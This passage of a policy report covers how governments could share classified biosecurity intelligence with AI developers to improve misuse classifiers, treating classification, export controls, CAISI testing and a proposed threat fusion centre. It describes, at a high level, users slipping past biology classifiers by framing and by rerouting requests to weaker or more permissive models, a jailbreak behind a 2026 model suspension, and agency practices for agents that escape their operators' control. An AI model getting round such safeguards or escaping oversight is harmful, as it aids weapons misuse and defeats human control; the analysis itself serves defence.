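Officials can use the order to classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a developer's model works out a dangerous biological fact from published research, that fact isn't classified, even if the same fact is in a government file. Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act's "Restricted Data" category, which covers nuclear weapon designs no matter who worked them out. In 1979 the government used that act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the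 hydrogen bomb whose author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case months later, after another publication printed similar material, so the courts never settled how far the act applies to people who work out a secret for themselves.

Controlled unclassified information is material that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. People need an authorised purpose to read it, but they don't need a clearance. A company has to keep it on systems that meet federal security rules. An agency that wanted a developer's whole safeguards team to read its risk indicators would probably try to put them in this category.

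| Restriction | What brings material under it | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | An official's judgement that release would harm national security | People with a clearance, a signed agreement and a need to know |
| Restricted Data | Its subject, such as nuclear weapon design | People with a clearance for nuclear secrets and a need to know |
| Controlled unclassified information | A law or policy that requires protection | People with an authorised purpose |
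| Export-controlled technical data | An entry on a control list, unless the information is public | US citizens and permanent residents; other people depending on nationality |

### When a trained model becomes classified

Under the rule of derivative classification, anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over its marking. The 2009 order predates today's language models and doesn't mention model weights. But on an ordinary reading, a classifier trained on Secret reports would count as Secret until someone showed that it revealed nothing from them, and privacy research offers no reliable way to show that. The developer could then run the classifier only on approved secure systems, which are cut off from the public service it was meant to protect.

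Under the same reading, a refusal might count as a disclosure if it confirms to a member of the public that a certain step matters, when that fact is secret. Officials can avoid both problems by lowering the material's classification before training starts, as NNSA did with its nuclear indicators. Someone with that authority then decides, line by line, what the public classifier may learn. The classification requirements are therefore a reason to use rules rather than raw examples, as is the evidence on leaks.

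The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, is the closest thing to a public plan for training on secret data. It gives agencies 120 days to start exchanging data and models across their separate secure networks, and 90 days to draw up a computing roadmap that includes high-security AI facilities. Agencies may also use commercial models that a company or their own staff have customised. These steps bring a company's model to the government's data for the government's own use, but nothing in the public text lets the company take the trained model back out to protect its customers. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so outsiders can't rule out such an arrangement.

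### How export law slows work with foreign experts

Many leading biosecurity experts are not American. Under the U.S. "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office counts as an export to Canada. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how this affects safety testing.

Two sets of regulations apply. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover technology with both civilian and military uses, including unpublished know-how for producing certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, including biological agents designed or modified for use as weapons.

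Suppose a developer asks two foreign scientists, one British and one from a country outside the 43-member Australia Group, to label 300 borderline questions. If the questions contain only EAR-controlled information, the British scientist can probably start at once, because the rules require no licence for much of this technology when it goes to a member country. The other scientist will probably need a licence, which can take a month or more. If some of the questions contain ITAR-controlled information, both scientists need the State Department's permission. The ITAR has exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but these do not cover controlled information about biological agents.

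Developers often want to finish an evaluation in a few weeks. They can delay the release, use only American testers, or share the material anyway and risk civil and criminal penalties. They face the same choice again if the tests reveal a weakness, because the engineers who repair the classifier may also need to see the controlled information.

Bloomfield and colleagues don't count how many evaluations these rules have delayed. Their best evidence of a real problem is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Companies have an interest in asking for fewer rules, but this request was narrow and fits the legal analysis.

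Both sets of regulations exempt information that is already public, so a constitution written from textbooks can go to a colleague of any nationality, but a confidential list of indicators may not. The exemption helps less with test results, because companies keep them confidential and a model can combine public facts into something new that the rules control.

US citizens may not provide any service that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, so American testers who prompt a model to describe such work might also worry that this ban applies to them. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing is plainly different, but they want the Commerce Department to confirm it.

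Developers can avoid some of the delay under existing law, because both departments can issue permits that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. A developer that tests four models a year and waits a month for a licence each time would wait a total of 12 months over three years. A three-year permit would reduce that to one month, although a new foreign expert would need separate approval. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose exceptions for approved organisations, which would have to screen their staff, keep records of their tests and accept audits.

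They don't want to abolish the controls, because if a public chatbot gives controlled information to a foreign user, that could itself be an export for which the developer is responsible. The law therefore gives developers a reason to test and to block such answers with misuse classifiers, even though it also slows down testing.

### What the existing channels pass on

Companies already exchange confidential material with the US government, mainly through CAISI. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, bringing the total to five developers. CAISI staff test models before and after release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. They had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. The agreements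 also support testing in classified environments, where officials can include secret details in their questions.

Officials from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members in November 2024 included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. They develop tests together and give feedback on the results. The taskforce may be the most useful part of the system for biology, where the government's knowledge is scattered across agencies. Its legal basis is less certain now that NSPM-11 has replaced the Biden-era memorandum that the taskforce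 put into effect.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from a biological evaluation by who should see it. The public can see the general method, the limitations and, in most cases, the main findings. Fully specified threat models go only to trusted contacts such as government agencies and other developers, and stay mostly private if the threat is very severe. Training data and specific weaknesses go only to the people responsible for the model. A private test set can go to developers, evaluators or security officials who need it for a decision.

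Under these guidelines, a developer could receive a hidden test set more easily than it could receive another company's training examples. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that evaluators can share details of a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. This works for a flaw in a filter but not for a dangerous fact about biology, because nobody can fix the fact.

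| Channel | What reaches the developer | Training material for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Test results and feedback, including from classified tests | None announced |
| TRAINS Taskforce | Advice from agency experts, through CAISI | None announced |
| UK AISI's work with OpenAI | Reports of weaknesses in safeguards | Only what OpenAI can make from those reports |
| Frontier Model Forum tiers | Guidance on what to share; threat models from trusted contacts | The guidance keeps it private |

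The NNSA arrangement is unusual among these channels because a government agency wrote something for a developer to train on. CAISI describes the agreements as supporting information-sharing, so they could allow the same for biology, but NIST doesn't mention a plan for this. It also doesn't report how many of the 40 evaluations concerned biology or used classified questions.

### What developers see and governments don't

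Information also flows from AI companies to the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also serve a weapons programme. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, as well as the specific agents and techniques. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

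The classifier's results varied widely between cases. In the first, it blocked requests for help with a grant application to make a virus more dangerous, which led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. In the second, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models kept a researcher on its weakest ones, where Claude gave mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude drafted an entire grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system, and nothing blocked it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases concerned toxins, and the work went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds with medical uses.

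These cases help show which secrets would be worth sharing. In the first, the text of the application worried Anthropic partly because the work would take place at a military research institute. In the fourth, investigators considered international assessments of the country's compliance with weapons agreements. A better list of dangerous topics would not have provided either clue. A government could help more in such cases by telling the developer which institutions belong to a weapons programme. That information may expose a source if it leaks, but it doesn't help anyone make a weapon. It would be most useful to the people who investigate flagged accounts, since users can hide where they work.

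Anthropic argues that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, so the most capable biological models should be available only through trusted access programmes. It also wants to retain enough data to notice misuse. The platform in the first case used a service that stores no customer data. Many businesses have good reasons to want this, but it also hides misuse from the developer.

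Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This figure can't be used as *n*, the number of serious attempts in the break-even rule, because it includes harmless work and leaves out terrorists, lone attackers and anyone Anthropic failed to notice.

Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with other affected AI companies and with government authorities. But the operator had access again within days, and later changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. A warning from one developer therefore protects the public only if other developers act on it.

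Anthropic has a point that developers see information governments lack. In the fifth case, a researcher asked Claude to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress reports to a national programme. An intelligence agency would probably value that detail, which Anthropic obtained without spying. But Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and nobody outside the company can check how it interpreted them.

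Developers can also use such findings without waiting for a government. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It reports that it updated Claude's classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors and extended its monitoring to risky patterns of behaviour that the study revealed.

Exchange has been faster in cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in December 2026 Anthropic announced a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack some of the newest encryption. That week NSA, citing discoveries by AI companies, issued an advisory on strengthening government systems. Biology is harder because engineers can replace a weak cipher, but there may be no quick remedy for a dangerous organism, and a warning about it may itself be hazardous.

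### Hersman's fusion centre

Hersman proposes a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center to pass classified information in both directions. She would start with biology because specialists largely agree that AI's biological risks are coming and because no established channel exists for them.

The government would contribute threat intelligence, and cleared staff from government and the developers would combine it with what the developers see. Companies would report suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not identifiable user logs or trade secrets. The centre would also run classified tests of models and judge whether particular data is too dangerous to release.

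Most of a developer's staff would never enter. Clearances are slow, and in practice only US citizens get them, so Hersman wants a small core of cleared experts. Others would receive a "read-on", a one-time briefing on a particular secret. For everyone else, the centre would write tear-line reports, which have the full text above a line and a less secret version below it. These readers would get only the lower part.

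In the soft-drink example, the company writes above the line that a worker at a rival firm has revealed that the rival is stuck on the temperature at one stage. Below the line, it writes that people who ask about temperatures at several stages deserve attention. The lower version protects the worker, but its readers still learn that temperature matters. Like any paraphrase, a tear line protects a source better than it protects dangerous content. The same is true of Hersman's plan to lower classifications over time, because a method of making a weapon may be just as dangerous after ten years, even though the source may by then be safe.

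The other half of Hersman's proposal is legal protection. Firewalls would prevent officials from using shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement, and "safe harbours" would reduce the liability of companies that take part in good faith. A joint board of company and government representatives would oversee the centre. Competitors that pool information can break antitrust law, so the centre would hold anonymised data itself instead of having the companies exchange it. The centre would also need a solution to the export rules, which can make it safer for a company to stay silent about a worrying result. Hersman thinks Congress may have to change these rules.

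Hersman wants officials to respond rapidly when someone misuses a model, but also wants to keep the centre away from domestic law enforcement. These aims conflict when a developer reports what looks like a real plot, because the police have to be told. A workable charter would probably forbid officials from using a report against the company that sent it, but allow them to act against the person it describes. They might then need that person's identity, which the plan keeps out of routine reports. The centre could leave that step to the courts, which can already order a company to disclose it.

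### Other proposals

Hersman lists the idea with several others. IAPS proposes designating a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks and creating a National AI Reserve Corps of experts whom the government would vet in advance and call on as needed. CSET also favours sharing, and the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, recommends in *Prepared not Paralyzed* that the government share more information with the industry.

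A designated point of contact is easier to set up than a new centre, but it doesn't provide secure rooms, computers or cleared staff. Hersman argues that existing bodies lack what the work requires. The reserve corps deals with part of the staffing problem. It could also help reduce bias, because scientists from outside the agencies are more likely to notice threats that officials have overlooked.

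The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) had earlier suggested a public-private forum for government, industry and biosecurity experts. It focused on specialised biological models, not chatbots. Unlike Hersman's board, which would include companies and the government, the forum would include biosecurity experts as a separate group. Their inclusion matters for a classifier because much biological knowledge lies outside government, and because scientists suffer most from false alarms.

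Nobody has shown that one of these bodies would improve a classifier more than another. The cheapest useful version would be a small security-cleared team, without the full centre, that only ranks threats for developers and runs hidden tests. The test results would show whether to consider giving developers technical detail as well.

### Small developers, foreign developers and open weights

Any arrangement based on clearances favours large American companies. A start-up may have no cleared staff and no secure room, and a French or Chinese developer can't get US clearances for its own employees. Hersman accepts that the centre would begin with American participants. She suggests working through existing links between the US and British institutes, and later through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

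Leaving some developers out reduces the benefit of sharing, because a user refused by one chatbot can try another. In the earlier break-even example, sharing was worthwhile if the chance of a leak was below 1% a year. If half the people stopped because of the secret material got the same help from a developer outside the arrangement, sharing would prevent half as much harm, and the chance of a leak would have to be below 0.5% a year.

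Some of the excluded developers could still have their models checked with hidden tests. The cleared team could test a small company's public chatbot without giving the company anything secret, then report a score. Foreign companies could use a similar service from their own governments. A company with a poor score could hire biosecurity specialists to work on the problem using public sources.

Open-weight models are a harder case, because a classifier that anyone can download can't safely contain a secret. A company that hosts an open-weight model on its own servers could still send conversations through a closed classifier, which a trusted organisation might run for many hosts. But the hosts would have to let an outsider read their customers' conversations, and a person who runs the model at home would not use the classifier.

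### Decisions that nobody may explain

A cleared employee may know why a classifier should block a topic but be forbidden to tell the colleague who maintains the classifier. If that colleague wants to relax a rule because it blocks many vaccine researchers, the cleared employee can object but can't explain why. The colleague can't judge whether the objection is based on strong intelligence or a mistake. Over time, the team may either defer to every objection or start to ignore them.

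The number of cases makes this worse. In the hypothetical service described earlier, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flagged 500 biology conversations a day. If two cleared employees could each review 50 conversations a day, they could review only a fifth of those false alarms, even if they did nothing else. Uncleared staff therefore have to review most of the flags, using instructions they can read and understand.

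A developer could limit the damage by asking for a short unclassified reason for each secret rule and a date on which the rule expires unless officials renew it. It could also record how many conversations each rule blocks. If a rule blocked 2,000 researchers and no apparent attackers, an uncleared manager could then ask a second cleared expert to review it. Someone would have to defend the rule again, but the manager wouldn't learn the secret.

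### The suspension of June 2026

Sharing also requires trust, which was badly damaged in June 2026. Hersman recounts that on 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5, a model with hazardous cyber abilities, and Fable 5, a version of it with safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision and said a narrow jailbreak that did not work universally had prompted it. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman writes that the government's use of its control seemed punitive and arbitrary.

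The episode gives developers a reason not to report weaknesses. If a company expected a 10% chance that reporting a jailbreak would lead to another 18-day suspension, each report would cost it nearly two days of sales on average. The public benefits if the government knows about the weakness, but the company loses the sales. Companies would probably stop making informal reports first, since no agreement requires them.

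Officials can reasonably reply that a government must be able to act when a safeguard fails, and that a jailbreak that seems narrow to a developer may look serious to someone with secret intelligence. That argument is hard for outsiders to assess, which makes agreed procedures more important. If both sides had agreed beforehand how to test a reported jailbreak and what result would justify a suspension, Anthropic could have contested the finding instead of the government's motives.

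A promise from the executive branch would be a weak protection, because the officials who make it can withdraw it. Hersman cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as an example of a stronger protection. It protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but Congress gave it an expiry date.

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for reasons that include threat-intelligence sharing and testing. A company in a dispute with the administration could therefore keep exchanging threat information only if an agency head allowed it, which is too uncertain for a classifier that depends on regular official updates.

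### What followed the June memorandum

NSPM-11 gave the Defense and Energy Departments, NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October to develop partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. Their stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and attack, and the section on them does not mention biology. The memorandum also ordered work to begin on a reserve of AI experts from outside government, much like the one IAPS suggested.

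The administration's other measures of that period focus on computer attacks. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and let NSA's director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out compulsory licences. Mondaq's *Executive Order On Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (2026) adds that a clearinghouse will coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws. A biological version would also need a secret test, an agreement that protects the developer and an official in charge. No such version has been publicly announced.

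In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and AI companies were developing secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". On 5 October, two days after the deadline for the partnerships, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the government's latest AI security project did not include its main civilian cyber agency. According to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), the CIA opened an office to deal with companies, and NSA planned a centre devoted to AI. Both changes mainly serve the agencies' own use of AI.

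On 16 October, three agencies published voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their operators' control. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask developers to share details of such incidents with NSA and CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The practices define these incidents as only those in which an agent takes actions that nobody instructed it to take. Asking a chatbot for help with a weapon is an instruction, so the reporting channel doesn't cover the misuse that a biological classifier is meant to detect.

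CAISSI, the agency with the most experience of testing models, has grown weaker. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A longer copy of the story, Head Topics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives CAISSI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings on subjects including bioweapons, while others hope that the connection will bring more money and influence.

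Outside auditors may fill part of the gap. In late September, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. By December, the companies had promised to appoint auditors by the end of the year and wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). If a company's classifier relied on classified rules, its auditors would need clearances to examine those rules. Without clearances, they could check only how the classifier behaved.

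NIST has taken a small step toward hidden testing. In July it launched a programme that measures how models perform on data their developers can't see, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Officials could test models on secret biological questions in the same way if they used a secure facility and cleared staff. They would also have to publish at least the scores and false-positive rates, a kind of openness that CAISI has recently abandoned.
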